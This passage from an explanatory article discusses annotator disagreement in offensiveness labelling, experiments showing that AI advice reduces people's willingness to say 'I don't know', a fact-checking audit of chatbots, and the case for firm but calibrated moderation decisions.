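Fleisig and colleagues built a system to recover that information. One model predicts which group a text targets. Another predicts how offensive a particular annotator will rate the text, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very), using the text, the annotator's demographic details and their answers to a survey about online experiences. The system's average error for individual ratings was 0.69, compared with 0.88 for a model that saw only the text. For the average rating among members of the targeted group, the error fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Three facts about each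 annotator (race, use of social media, and whether they consider toxic posts a problem) predicted individual ratings about as well as the full set of demographic details.

The researchers suggest sending a post to human moderators when the targeted group's predicted view differs from the majority's. This rule would catch the post in the example, which a confidence threshold might miss. But the rule depends on identifying the right group, and the system named exactly the right groups for only 58 of the 100 texts the researchers checked by hand. Its predictions were also among the least accurate for transgender annotators, so the rule may work worst for some of the people it is meant to protect. Fleisig and colleagues caution that members of a group don't all share the same opinions, and that predicted ratings are no substitute for recruiting more annotators from these groups.

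Age can have a similar effect. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that older adults can hold distinctive views on ageing, while most crowd workers are younger. A model that labels posts about old age with 98% confidence may have learned from labels given by very few older people.

### Advice that leaves no room for "I don't know"

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually have only its answer to judge by, whereas moderators and dataset builders can set rules for when to distrust a model. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how such advice affects people's own judgment in five experiments with 3,132 participants.

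Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. Some had access to advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions it nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice could not count as sensible delegation. In some conditions, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The table gives the share of questions participants declined.

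| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, live advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, prerecorded advice on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4, advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

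The second experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Access to AI raised average confidence from 38 to 74 when money was at stake, and from 30 to 76 when it wasn't. But across the experiments that measured accuracy, participants without money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI. They answered more questions with AI and still got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct.

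Declining paid better than answering whenever a participant had less than an even chance of being right. By a rough calculation from the second experiment, participants with money at stake lost an average of about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and 38 cents with it. The incentive made them request advice slightly less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4.

The experiments are good evidence that people defer to an available answer, but weaker evidence about the effect of overconfident wording, because Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary how certain the advice sounded. A comparison with hedged advice, such as "I'm not sure, but possibly red", would show whether hedging makes people more willing to say "I don't know". The researchers also didn't test advice that is usually right, when following it might be better than saying "I don't know".

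*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) suggests that telling people how reliable an AI adviser is can help. Its participants judged whether people in game-show transcripts were lying. Poor AI advisers made participants less accurate than they were alone, but their accuracy recovered once the researchers disclosed how accurate the advisers were. Good advisers helped with or without disclosure. A calibrated confidence score would offer similar information for each answer, although the experiment disclosed only overall accuracy.

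Evidence from deployed chatbots is mixed. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), covers 22 questions. Fact-checkers scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also presented one nation's rule as if it applied throughout the UK, when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

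That last error resembles giving only one answer when opinion is split, because the reader gets no sign that other answers exist. The benchmark did not compare the chatbots' confidence with their accuracy, so it can't show how well calibrated they were.

Chatbots can also leave people better informed. The UK's AI Security Institute studied people researching four political issues during an election. Their belief in true information rose and their belief in false information fell, by about as much with a chatbot as with an internet search.

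The film questions all have right answers, and Full Fact judged mainly whether claims were accurate, current and properly qualified, though some of its questions touched on contested topics such as voter ID. Applying either result to judgments of offence or sarcasm is therefore an inference. The results may not carry over if people trust their own sense of what is offensive more than their memory of a film. They could also understate the problem, because someone who accepts a wrong answer about the colour of a uniform can find the mistake by watching the film, but has no such way to check a confident verdict on whether a joke was cruel.

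### The case for a firm answer

Some decisions have to be made even when people disagree. A post either stays up or comes down, and a 60% estimate from a model doesn't settle which. Leaving the choice to individual moderators is less fair to users. If a post divides moderators 60–40, two of them judging it independently will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time, so the outcome depends on who reviews the post. A model that applies one written rule treats identical posts identically, and users can learn the rule and challenge it.

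This is a good argument for firm decisions, but they don't require false probabilities. Suppose a children's site considers it twice as bad to leave an offensive post up as to remove a harmless one. If it gives every reader's judgment equal weight, it should remove any post that more than a third of readers find offensive. A political forum with the opposite priorities should remove a post only if more than two thirds do. If 60% of readers find a post offensive, the site removes it and the forum keeps it. Both can apply their rules without exception. But if the model puts that share at 98%, both remove the post, and the forum unknowingly breaks its own policy.

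A written rule that clearly covers a post can justify higher confidence, but rules are not always that clear. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, notes that annotators of German hate speech often disagree even with detailed guidelines. When trained people can't agree how the rule applies to a post, a platform may still need a consistent verdict, but it also needs to record that the case was close. It can then hear appeals on those posts first and see where the rule needs rewriting.
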